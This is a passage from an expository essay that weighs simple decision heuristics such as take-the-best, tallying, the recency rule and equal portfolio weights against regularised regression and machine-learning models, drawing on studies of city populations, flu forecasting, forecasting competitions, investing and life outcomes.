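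In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger alternatives: a neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that compare new cases with stored examples. The task was to compare city populations. Take-the-best matched or beat all four when the training sample contained up to 40 percent of the cities, but the complex methods did better with larger samples.

In 2006 Brighton found a flaw in the comparison. Chater and colleagues had tested each method on all the cities, including those in its training sample, so a method could score well by memorising their populations. For example, someone who memorised the populations of 80 percent of the cities and guessed about the rest would know the answer for about 64 percent of all pairs and guess half of the others correctly, for a score of 82 percent. With 40 percent of the cities memorised, the score would be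 only 58 percent. When Brighton tested the methods only on cities outside the training sample, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. He found similar results for most of the 20 data sets.

Take-the-best seems to owe this success to how it orders its cues. It computes each cue's validity separately, ignoring how the cues are related. A "greedy" version chooses the best cue, then recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs still undecided. In the example, the football-team cue leaves four pairs undecided, A–B, C–D, C–E and D–E. The port cue distinguishes only A–B, and does so incorrectly, so its validity falls from 0.75 to 0. The university cue's validity rises from 0.67 to 1. The new validities reflect how the cues overlap, but they are based on fewer pairs and so depend more on chance features of the sample. On the city problem, the greedy ordering reduced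 the accuracy of take-the-best to about the level of the complex methods.

However, the greedy version sometimes predicts better than take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two in artificial environments, where they knew the true pattern and could separate bias from variance. The greedy version did better in a binary environment, which had one object for every combination of cue values. Each object's score was its combination read as a binary number, so with three cues, 000 scores 0, 011 scores 3 and 111 scores 7. The cues are unrelated, and weights of 4, 2 and 1 describe the scores exactly. Take-the-best did better in a staircase environment. With five cues, its objects in rising order were 00001, 00011, 00111, 01111 and 11111, so the cues are highly correlated and never wrong when they distinguish two objects. Neither version had much bias in either environment, so the difference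 came almost entirely from variance.

The loss in the binary environment does not fit easily with a common account of when take-the-best works. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000) describe the rule as ecologically rational where cues are noncompensatory and decline rapidly in validity. The binary weights are noncompensatory, yet the rule did worse there than its more laborious greedy version. One likely reason is that small samples make it hard to find the right order of cues. With three cues, the second and third have validities of 0.75 and 0.625. Among the pairs that the first cue cannot decide, they are right 100 and 75 percent of the time, so the greedy version has a wider gap to detect. On the staircase, any order of the cues gives correct answers, so searching more carefully for the best one can't help.

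A rule whose form suits an environment can still perform worse than a rival, because it may need more data to estimate its parameters. Advice about when to use tallying is also unsettled. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, early research found that it worked well when cues were correlated, while later research recommended it when cues were only weakly correlated.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

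All these contests leave out methods that use information about weights or correlations but give it less influence. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, studied such methods and concluded that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. Their starting point was ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

misfit to the data + θ Σ wⱼ²

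This resembles Wilson's penalty on polynomials, except that it treats every weight alike. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a bell-curve prior centred on zero, and a narrower curve means a stronger penalty.

In the "half-ridge" model, the direction of each cue is known in advance. For instance, having an airport can only make a city more likely to be the larger of two. The prior for each weight is therefore half a bell curve, which excludes values on the wrong side of zero. Its spread, η, determines how far the data can move the weights. If η is very large, the model is a regression whose weights must have the right signs. As η shrinks towards zero, the weights also shrink, but they become more nearly equal.

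Suppose there are two uncorrelated cues, and the data alone suggest weights of 0.6 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. Combining these estimates with the prior gives the following average weights:

| Spread of the prior (η) | First cue | Second cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.601 | 0.258 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.306 | 0.158 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0085 | 0.0082 | 1.05 |

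The first cue outweighs two cues like the second only in the top row. In the limit, every weight becomes about 0.8η and the ratio becomes exactly 1. The model chooses the option with the higher total, so equal weights, however small, lead to the same choices as tallying.

In the limit, the prior still allows some cues to matter more than others. But its average weight is the same for every cue, and it is so strong that no amount of data can move the estimates apart. The proof depends on knowing each cue's direction, because with a full bell curve as the prior, the average weight would be zero for every cue, and the relative sizes of the shrunken weights would still depend on the data.

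Parpart and colleagues tested the half-ridge model on Czerlinski's 20 data sets, training it on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and testing it on the rest. They tried 21 prior strengths and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. A prior of intermediate strength was the most accurate in all 20 data sets at every training size. Even regression with almost no prior was more accurate than tallying, because the model was given the direction of every cue. In earlier comparisons, regression had lost accuracy by getting some directions wrong when data were scarce.

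Giving the model the direction of each cue helped substantially. The researchers took these directions from the full data sets, including the test cases, which no real forecaster could do. Common sense often supplies a cue's direction, but it's hard to know in advance, for example, whether an older house will sell for more or less.

They also built a model that learns cue directions from the training data and approaches take-the-best as its prior gets stronger. The model copies the outcome once for each cue and predicts every copy from all the cues. The prior shrinks only the weights that connect a cue to the copies made for other cues. With an infinitely strong prior, each cue predicts only its own copy, with a weight of 2 × validity − 1, so a cue no better than chance (validity 0.5) gets a weight of zero. The model then follows the copy with the largest predicted value, which comes from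 the most valid cue that distinguishes the options. With no prior, the model makes the same choices as ordinary regression.

This model is a less convincing account of take-the-best than the half-ridge model is of tallying. Parpart and colleagues call it misspecified because it treats one outcome as several. They also had to add a rule to follow the largest prediction, because the prior alone does not produce a decision based on one cue. But the model does not need to be given the cue directions in advance. With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it in 11. Intermediate priors usually beat both the heuristic and ordinary regression, so the main finding does not depend on giving the model the cue directions.

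In the house-price data, the better method depended on the size of the training sample. The data cover 22 houses, which make 231 pairs, and ten cues such as the number of bedrooms and fireplaces. Take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression after training on 20 pairs, but worse after training on 100. Those 100 pairs are not fully independent, because each house appears in about nine of them on average. The test pairs were new, but most of the houses in them were not, which is a milder version of the flaw Brighton found in Chater's study. When Parpart and colleagues chose houses or other objects at random instead of pairs, accuracy fell by a few percentage points, and methods close to ordinary regression lost the most. Priors of intermediate strength still predicted best.

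These findings also affect what engineers could learn from human judgement. In one experiment that Gigerenzer and Brighton discuss, participants followed take-the-best's search step in 75 percent of cases, its stopping step in 80 percent and its decision step in 89 percent, but only a third of participants followed all three consistently. Parpart and colleagues suggest that people might use all the information but give some of it less weight, and so only appear to follow a heuristic. If so, an engineer who programmed take-the-best would be copying a simplified description of people's behaviour.

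Saving effort is still a reason to use a heuristic. Parpart and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their analysis, but gathering information often takes money or time. If each cue were a medical test, a rule that usually needed two or three tests might be preferable to a slightly more accurate one that needed eight.

### The reply that priors also need choosing

A Bayesian method gives the best possible predictions on average if its prior and its model of the data are correct. Brighton replies that this requires knowledge of the environment that people facing real uncertainty do not have. A heuristic can predict well even when its assumptions are false, because it has low variance. In his view, rewriting a heuristic as a Bayesian model with an extreme prior doesn't show that its user was solving a Bayesian problem.

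This is a good answer to the claim that more information always helps, which is true only if the model is correct. But it doesn't explain away the results on the 20 data sets, where, by Brighton's own test of comparing predictions, the intermediate models were more ecologically rational than tallying.

The difficulty of choosing a prior limits what the tests establish. Parpart and colleagues identified the best strength of the prior for each data set by comparing accuracy on the test cases. They showed that a better model than the heuristic existed, but not that a forecaster with ten training pairs would have found it. The best strength stayed roughly the same as the training sample grew, so experience with one problem might help with later problems of the same kind. But the best strength varied between data sets.

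A later study tried to make this choice less risky. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, in *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2021), first fit a heuristic to the training data and then use its weights, p, as the target of the penalty:

misfit to the data + θ Σ (wⱼ − pⱼ)²

Ordinary ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, which amounts to guessing that no cue matters. The modified version pulls the weights towards a heuristic that already predicts fairly well. If θ is too large, the method behaves like tallying or take-the-best. With plenty of data, it can still learn where the heuristic is wrong.

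Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues trained the method on 50 pairs from each of the same 20 data sets. Ordinary ridge regression also did well at its best setting, but its accuracy fell towards chance at very high penalties. The versions based on heuristics remained accurate at every setting. A third version, which pulled the weights towards a shuffled copy of the ordinary regression weights, was not robust, so the choice of target matters. The pattern was similar when they trained the methods on 100 cases to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign.

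The collapse of ordinary ridge regression is a little puzzling. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change which option has the higher total, so in exact arithmetic even tiny weights should give useful answers. The limited precision of computer arithmetic may have caused part of the collapse. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that extreme penalties may seldom be a problem in practice. They also warn that the method uses the training data twice, once to fit the heuristic and once to fit the regression, which could make it overconfident. It mainly helps by protecting against a badly chosen penalty, which is most useful when there are too few data to choose one carefully.

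### Choosing the right rule

Ecological rationality raises a similar problem about heuristics, because someone has to decide which rule suits the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three influences on this choice. The first is memory. If a visitor to Wimbledon has heard of only one of two players, the obvious rule is to bet on that player. If the visitor knows several facts about both, take-the-best becomes possible. The second is feedback, since people tend to repeat strategies that have worked. The third is the structure of the environment. In a study of Swiss cities, recognising a city's name was a good guide to its population, with a validity of 0.86, but almost useless for judging its distance from the town of Interlaken, with a validity of 0.51. About 89 percent of participants relied on recognition when judging population and 54 percent when judging distance, so people evidently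 adjust, though many still used the cue where it hardly helped.

Feedback is least useful when data are scarce, which is when simple rules can help most. If one rule is right 75 percent of the time and another 70 percent, each needs about 640 separate test cases for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Testing both rules on the same cases usually requires fewer, but someone with only 20 past cases still can't reliably tell which is better.

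Fitting a toolbox of rules to its environment may also take too much computation. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) classifies this problem as NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hard part is finding a collection of rules, and a way of choosing between them, that together are good enough across many situations. A large number of possibilities isn't enough to make a problem hard in this sense. Twenty cues can be put in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, yet take-the-best finds its order quickly by calculating 20 validities and sorting them.

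*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) applies this point to the question of what people ought to do. Norms of rationality seem to make sense only if people can follow them. Heuristics appear to meet this condition, because they are easy to use and often accurate. But according to the paper, a process of adaptation that guaranteed even minimal rationality would need astronomical computing resources. Gigerenzer and Brighton criticised older theories for modelling the mind as if it had unlimited knowledge and computing power. If this result is right, their own theory may need similar computing power earlier, when the toolbox takes shape.

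Evolution might have solved the problem instead, but its resources are limited too. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that toolbox theory and two rival theories all try to make thinking manageable by shifting part of the problem elsewhere.

A defender of the toolbox could reply that nobody needs a guarantee. A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most cases that arise, much as Wolpert's theorem covers patternless worlds that learners rarely meet. People might also get by with a toolbox that works in familiar situations and fails in some others. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves no assurance that adaptation will produce suitable rules, and it doesn't identify which environments make adaptation easy. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues,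 2022) proposes a computational model, based on meta-learning, of how people discover heuristics. In meta-learning, a system learns from many related problems how to approach new ones. That could explain where good rules come from without a search through every possible toolbox, but the system still needs earlier problems that resemble the later ones.

The range of models between regression and a heuristic simplifies an engineer's choice. A bank could pick one sensible target for the penalty and try 21 strengths on its set-aside records, which takes little computing time, instead of searching for a whole toolbox. This would probably lead to a good setting if the bank had thousands of loans on record. A bank with only 20 might have to borrow the setting from another lender, and it would then be assuming that the other lender's customers resemble its own.

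## Simple rules against complex models in forecasting

The 20 data sets in Czerlinski's contests are small, and the test cases came from the same source as the training cases. Forecasting epidemics, sales or share prices is a harder test, because the future may differ from everything on record. Fabi and Hagendorff cite such forecasts to argue that complex machine learning models have no apparent advantage in uncertain environments. Their evidence includes a study in which a one-line rule estimated influenza better than Google's model did. The strength of that evidence depends on how good Google's model was.

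### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates each week what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but its figures come out one to three weeks late. Google built Google Flu Trends to produce estimates sooner, using search data. Its engineers started with 50 million search queries and picked 45 whose combined frequency followed the CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 and 2008, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

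The model then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but from August 2011 to September 2013 the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50 percent. Google updated the model twice more and shut it down in 2015. A high correlation doesn't rule out errors like these, since estimates that are always 50 percent too high still correlate perfectly with the true values.

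Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the latest one published. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. In each of the ten regions of the United States, the rule was also closer in most weeks. A regression on the same single observation, with two parameters updated every week, was about as accurate as the rule.

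These results use the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures as the CDC first published them, the average errors were 0.27 for the rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. Google's model was still clearly less accurate than the rule, but the regression, which learned a little from past data, was now more accurate.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues give several reasons for Google's failure. The model was trained on years in which flu came in winter, so it was poorly suited to an outbreak that began in spring. People who were not ill also searched for flu terms because they had seen the news. The researchers argue that any model that relies substantially on past data would have had the same trouble with swine flu. The rule has no parameters to estimate, so in the error formula it has no variance from training.

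### A better model built on the same searches

At least one model that learned from past data was much more accurate than the last-value rule during swine flu. ARGO, the model in Yang, Santillana and Kou's (2015) *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combines the CDC's past figures with the frequencies of about 100 search terms. It re-estimates its weights every week from the previous two years of data. Regularisation sets most of the weights to zero, so ARGO used only 14 search terms in an average week. The table gives each model's root mean squared error as a multiple of the last-value rule's, so a number below 1 means the model beat the rule.

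| Model | March 2009 to July 2015 | Swine flu, 2009 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Regression on the last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |

Google's good result for swine flu comes from a version of its model that the company revised after the outbreak, possibly using data from the outbreak itself. ARGO underestimated the start of the outbreak because the CDC's past figures lowered its estimate. A week later, the model had corrected the error by giving less weight to those figures and more to the search data.

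ARGO also used seasonal patterns, which can be of some use when a model estimates how much weight to give them. They had looked worthless in the simplest test, where Katsikopoulos and colleagues predicted each week's figure from the same week a year earlier. That rule gives last year's figure all the weight, and its average error was 0.73 points, much worse than Google's.

Yang and colleagues designed ARGO after the outbreaks they tested it on, which may have improved its results. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) tested a later version more strictly in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*. They finalized their method for regional estimates in December 2016 and then applied it to the 2017–18 season, where its mean squared error was 41.5 percent of the last-value rule's. They also report that most entries in the CDC's 2015–16 forecasting challenge did worse than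 the rule. In that period, repeating the last figure was more accurate than Google and most other forecasters, but less accurate than the best complex model.

### Simplicity or adaptability

In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle (2021) argues that the flu study confuses simplicity with adaptability. Suppose the weekly figures vary around a steady mean with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows the mean has an expected squared error of 1. The last-value rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's, has an error of 2 because last week's random variation is added to this week's. If the mean then jumps by 3, a forecaster who keeps using the old mean has an error of 10 every week. The rule's error is 11 in the first week and 2 from then on.

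The rule recovers quickly because it drops outdated figures, as the short memory did in the earlier example of a bank's monthly losses. A complex model can do this too, as ARGO did by re-estimating its weights. Castle also points out that the rule can't forecast exponential growth. If weekly cases double from 100 to 200 to 400, it predicts 200 for the week when 400 people fall ill.

In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. In the example, it would predict 300, which is closer but still too low. On the flu data, it reduced the average error only slightly, and its percentage error was larger than that of repeating the last value.

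Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the study covers a single time series, compares very few methods, and gives only single-number forecasts, whereas a hospital planning its beds needs to know how bad an epidemic might get. They suggest training one model on many regions together, so that it can use data from places where an epidemic is further along to learn how it develops. Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that this is worth testing.

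### Flu and COVID-19 forecasts since 2021

FluSight, the CDC's annual flu forecasting challenge, compares many competing forecasts with a simple rule. Research groups and companies submit weekly forecasts with ranges, and since the 2021–22 season they have forecast hospital admissions. The simple rule, used as a baseline, repeats the last week's value and adds a range based on past weekly changes. The main measure, the weighted interval score, penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome, so lower is better.

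*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, when hospital admissions were a new target, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. In 2023–24, the baseline beat only 9 of 28 models, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. The entrants and scoring rules changed between seasons, so the trend is only approximate.

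The CDC also combines the submitted forecasts into an ensemble by taking their median, which treats every model alike. In 2023–24 this ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared it with six trained versions that gave more weight to models with good recent scores. These are the scores for national admissions:

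| Season | Best trained ensemble | Untrained median | Worst trained ensemble | Last-week baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,502 | 2,590 | 9,301 | 3,716 |
| 2023–24 | 1,650 | 1,804 | 2,005 | 2,454 |
| 2024–25 | 2,272 | 2,828 | 3,065 | 5,025 |

The untrained median's score was 30 percent better than the baseline's in the first season, 26 percent better in the second and 44 percent better in the third. The third season was also the most turbulent. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes two separate peaks and more than 50,000 admissions in the worst week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons. If simple rules worked best in fast-changing conditions, the baseline should have done relatively well that year.

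Part of the explanation is probably that these scores cover forecasts up to three weeks ahead, while the Google study tested only the current week. Repeating the last value gets riskier with each additional week. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), CDC warns that the ensemble, too, may not reliably predict rapid changes, and says its accuracy had dropped during such changes that season.

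A simple rule, the untrained median, did hold up well for combining the forecasts. In every season at least one trained ensemble beat it, but it was a different one each time, and nobody could have known in advance which one. Three of the trained ensembles lost to the last-week baseline in 2022–23. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the untrained median may be the better choice until one way of setting the weights proves consistently better. The median still depends on good forecasts, which came mostly from models far more complex than the baseline.

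*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons. Statistical models generally beat machine learning in the years when teams forecast doctor visits, but not consistently in more recent seasons. Forecasts tended to be more accurate the more years a team had taken part. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes one example, a model that adapts the technique behind AI image generators. It ranked ninth of 17 in its first season, partly because the unfinished program had a flaw in how it joined past weeks to future ones, so that result is weak evidence about complex models in general. Two years later, it was among the top models.

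AI systems can now do much of this development work. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite forecasting programs repeatedly, while a search procedure chose which versions to develop further. They tested the system on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecast period, it selected a model by its accuracy over the previous six weeks. Its average error score was 26, against 29 for the CDC's ensemble of expert forecasts. The test was retrospective, so the system did not face the expert teams' weekly deadlines.

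The system also combined pairs of existing methods, and ten of these hybrids beat the CDC's ensemble over a three-week test period. The successful hybrids most often used two simple models, one that forecasts from historical averages for the time of year and one that forecasts from recent values. In one hybrid, the historical average supplied the seasonal pattern and a machine learning model predicted short-term departures from it. A simple forecast can therefore be useful as a component even when it would be less accurate than other methods on its own.

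### Forecasting competitions

The broadest comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods come from the competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. In the fourth, M4, forecasters applied 61 methods to 100,000 time series from business, economics and other fields. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported in 2020 that none of the six pure machine learning entries beat a plain average of three standard statistical forecasts, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted version of the last-value rule.

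The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined a classical formula called exponential smoothing with a neural network. The formula estimated each series' current level and seasonal pattern, giving recent values more weight. The network, trained on many series at once, then predicted how each series would move from there. The combined method's error was between 9 and 10 percent lower than that of the plain average. Fabi and Hagendorff cite Smyl's paper among their evidence that complex models have no apparent superiority in forecasting, while Castle cites it to show that highly complex models can win. Castle's reading fits the result better, although the classical formula was an important part of the winning method.

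Machine learning clearly won the next competition, M5, in 2020. Teams forecast daily sales at Walmart stores using 42,840 related series, prices and a calendar of events. The winning team averaged several models built from decision trees, and its error was about 22 percent lower than that of the best statistical benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. But only about 7.5 percent of the more than 5,000 teams beat that benchmark, so a retailer would probably have done better with the simple method than with a team hired at random.

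A 2015 survey by Green and Armstrong, cited by both the flu study and Fabi and Hagendorff, collected 97 comparisons and found that complex methods increased forecast errors by 27 percent on average. That is a good reason to distrust a complex forecast from an unknown source, but because the average describes typical models rather than the best ones, it doesn't show that a forecaster who has tested several complex methods on new data should choose a simple one.

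M5 also shows why the type of data matters. A flexible model can learn little from a single short, noisy series. Trained on thousands of related series, it can learn how sales respond to a holiday or a price cut and apply this to a product with hardly any history. Ben Taieb and Taylor make the same point and mention that top entries in M4 had already trained on groups of series.

Developers train time-series foundation models on huge collections of series from many fields, and users can then apply them to a new series without further training. A common test, GIFT-Eval, has 28 data sets with observations at intervals from seconds to years. It measures errors relative to a seasonal last-value rule, which might predict that this Monday's sales will equal last Monday's. Amazon's Chronos-2, released in October 2025, had an average error roughly 30 percent below that rule's. This is a large advantage,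 although the many public series it was trained on may include some that resemble the test data.

Foundation models don't always beat well-built smaller ones. Aygün and colleagues had their system write a separate forecasting program for each data set in GIFT-Eval, and these programs beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard, including the foundation models. Many of the programs combined decision trees or split a series into parts. The system also wrote a single program for all the data sets, which estimates the level, the trend, the seasonal pattern and the effects of dates such as holidays, subtracting each before estimating the next. Statisticians have long split series in much the same way. This program was also highly competitive, so strong assumptions about a series' structure were still useful, though within a program with many more parts than a one-line rule.

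### Inactive customers

Retailers often want to know which past customers will buy again. A hiatus rule classifies customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for a fixed time, such as nine months. The standard statistical alternative, the Pareto/NBD model, assumes that each customer buys at random times, at their own average rate, until they stop for good at some unobserved moment. It uses all customers' purchase records to estimate how these rates and stopping times vary from customer to customer.

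Wübben and Wangenheim compared the hiatus rule with the model in 2008. As Brighton and Gigerenzer report the results, the rule was right about 83 percent of a clothing company's customers, 77 percent of an airline's and 77 percent of a music retailer's, while the model was right about 75, 74 and 77 percent. Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the difference to variance, because the rule has only one number to estimate. But that number came from experienced managers, not from the purchase data, so the study was partly a comparison between a model that used only the records and managers who had watched such customers for years.

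The Pareto/NBD model dates from 1987 and makes strong assumptions, so it isn't the strongest competitor for the hiatus rule. A later study by Artinger and colleagues (2018) compared the rule with better models, random forests and logistic regression, on 60 data sets about whether events such as purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks would recur. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the hiatus rule predicted more accurately than both. This is some of the best evidence for a simple rule in business, because random forests often do well on tabular data.

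The rule's success also depends on what is being forecast. Wübben and Wangenheim found that the statistical models were better at forecasting how much the whole customer base would buy. The hiatus rule only sorts customers into active and inactive, so it can't give a company the sales figure it needs to order stock. If a company also records website visits and complaints, it has information that the rule can't use, and the rule's advantage may be smaller.

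### Equal portfolio weights

An investor can divide money among N funds by putting 1/N into each. Harry Markowitz's theory, which earned him a Nobel Prize, instead finds the weights that give the best combination of expected return and risk. To use it, the investor has to estimate the funds' expected returns, variances and correlations.

In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal weights with 14 optimising models on seven data sets of returns. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe interest rate by the standard deviation of returns. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights on new data, even though several had features to limit estimation error.

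Expected returns are especially hard to estimate. If a fund's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percent, their average over 120 months has a standard error of 5/√120 = 0.46 percent a month, or about 5.5 percentage points a year. The true difference between two funds may be only one or two points. An optimiser that uses these averages unadjusted will put large sums into funds that were merely lucky. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Markets are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

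In 2010 Kritzman, Page and Turkington replied that the fault lay in the inputs. Investors need not treat a fund's average return over the last five or ten years as the best forecast of its future return. They built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios, using longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions about returns, and found that these usually beat equally weighted portfolios. One of their approaches ignores expected returns and only minimises risk, which investors can estimate more reliably.

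This is a good reply, but it also supports part of the case for bias. The optimised portfolios improved because Kritzman and colleagues replaced noisy estimates with strong assumptions. Brighton and Gigerenzer mention a similar finding by Jagannathan and Ma from 2003. Banning negative weights often reduced a portfolio's risk, even when the ban was wrong in theory, because it limited the damage from estimation errors.

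In 2011 Tu and Zhou combined equal weights with the weights from optimising models and found that the combinations beat the 1/N rule in most of their tests. The heuristic-based priors of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use the same idea. Equal weights remain hard to beat when an investor has little data, but their better results in 2009 depended on a comparison with models that mostly overfitted short samples.

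### The "virtue of complexity"

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued that larger models also predict financial returns better, even though returns are so noisy that very large models seem unsuited to them. They forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 variables, such as dividend yields and interest rates. From these they generated up to 12,000 new features by taking randomly weighted sums and applying sines and cosines. They then trained a regularised regression on as few as 12 months of data, which gave it up to a thousand features for each observation. An investment strategy based on the forecasts generally performed better as the number of features increased. This resembles double descent, in which very large models can predict better than medium-sized ones.

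Stefan Nagel's critique, *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), examines what the large model does with 12 months of data. When features far outnumber observations, its forecast becomes a weighted average of the returns it was trained on:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the last 12 monthly returns, and a month gets a large weight w if its predictors resemble today's. Since dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The forecast is therefore close to an average of past returns that gives recent months more weight. The strategy buys after the market has risen and reduces its bets when the predictors are volatile.

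Nagel concludes that the model did well because a strategy of this kind happened to work in the historical data, and that it learned no predictive pattern from its 12 months of data. To test this, he applied the method to artificial data in which rises tended to be followed by falls. The method produced the same strategy, which now performed badly. If he is right, the 12,000 features amounted to a complicated recency rule, and a fair test would compare the model with a simple rule that follows recent returns.

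In 2025, Daniel Buncic attributed the apparent benefit of complexity partly to design choices, including a regression with no constant term. Kelly and Malamud defended their position in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity*. Nagel's argument undermines the most striking example of the theory that large, regularised models can predict well, and it shows that counting a model's features is a poor way to tell whether its forecasts are simple. It doesn't refute the general theory, because it applies mainly to short training periods.

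### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether complex models could predict how individual lives turn out. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables about them. Teams received the data up to age nine, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. These included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction.

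In 2020, Salganik and colleagues reported the results of 160 teams. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many of the others were worse.

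The best complex model beat the simple one only narrowly, and with so many teams taking part, poor modeling is unlikely to explain the small gap. One possible reason is that about 2,100 training families are too few for a model to learn from 13,000 variables. Another is noise, such as a new teacher after age nine affecting a child's grades. Members of the same research group later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed, and in 2024 they described some errors that more data could reduce and others that it could not.

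More data have helped predict at least one other life outcome. In 2023 Savcisens and colleagues trained the model life2vec on Danish registers covering about six million people, and it predicted early death better than simpler methods. This result doesn't show that a larger study would make grades or evictions much easier to predict. If most of the remaining error is noise, a bigger model and a four-variable regression will be wrong about most of the same children.

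## Human cognitive biases built into learning algorithms

Many of the simple rules in these forecasting contests, such as repeating the latest figure, ignore most of the available data, but that doesn't make them cognitive biases. The fourth premise of Fabi and Hagendorff's argument is that systematic errors in human judgement are useful restrictions for a learning algorithm. A few researchers have tested this by building a known human error into an algorithm and measuring the effect.

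### A spam filter with two human tendencies

In *A machine learning model with human cognitive biases*, Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa (2018) added two human tendencies to a spam filter. The first, symmetric bias, is reading "if p then q" as "if q then p". People who know that rain makes the ground wet tend to infer from wet ground that it has rained, though a sprinkler may be responsible. The second, mutually exclusive bias, is reading "if p then q" as "if not p then not q". A boy who hears that he can't play if he doesn't tidy his room assumes that he can play if he does. In strict logic the two biases are the same mistake, because their conclusions are equivalent, but they can differ when the statements are only probable.

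The researchers started from a naive Bayes filter. For each word in a message, it looks up the share of spam messages that contain the word, and multiplies these shares together. It does the same with legitimate messages and picks the class with the larger product. Let a be the share of messages in one class that contain a word and b the share that do not, and let c and d be the same two shares in the other class. Naive Bayes uses a. The modified filter uses

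(a + K) / (1 + K + L), where K = bd/(b + d) and L = ac/(a + c)

Suppose "casino" appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate messages. Naive Bayes treats the word as 20 to 1 evidence for spam. Here K is about 0.44, and K and L are the same for both classes, so the modified odds are 0.64 to 0.45, or about 1.4 to 1. The effect on rare words is even larger. If a word occurred in 2 of 100 spam messages and in no legitimate ones, naive Bayes would give any message containing it a 100 percent probability of being spam, while the modified odds would be 1.04 to 1.

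In effect, the two human tendencies add the same number to both shares, which pulls the evidence from every word towards neutral. Statisticians call this smoothing, an old form of regularisation. Ordinary smoothing adds an amount that shrinks as data accumulate, whereas K stays near one half for any rare word. The paper's formula for naive Bayes includes no smoothing, so the results can't show whether the human tendencies helped or whether ordinary smoothing would have done as well.

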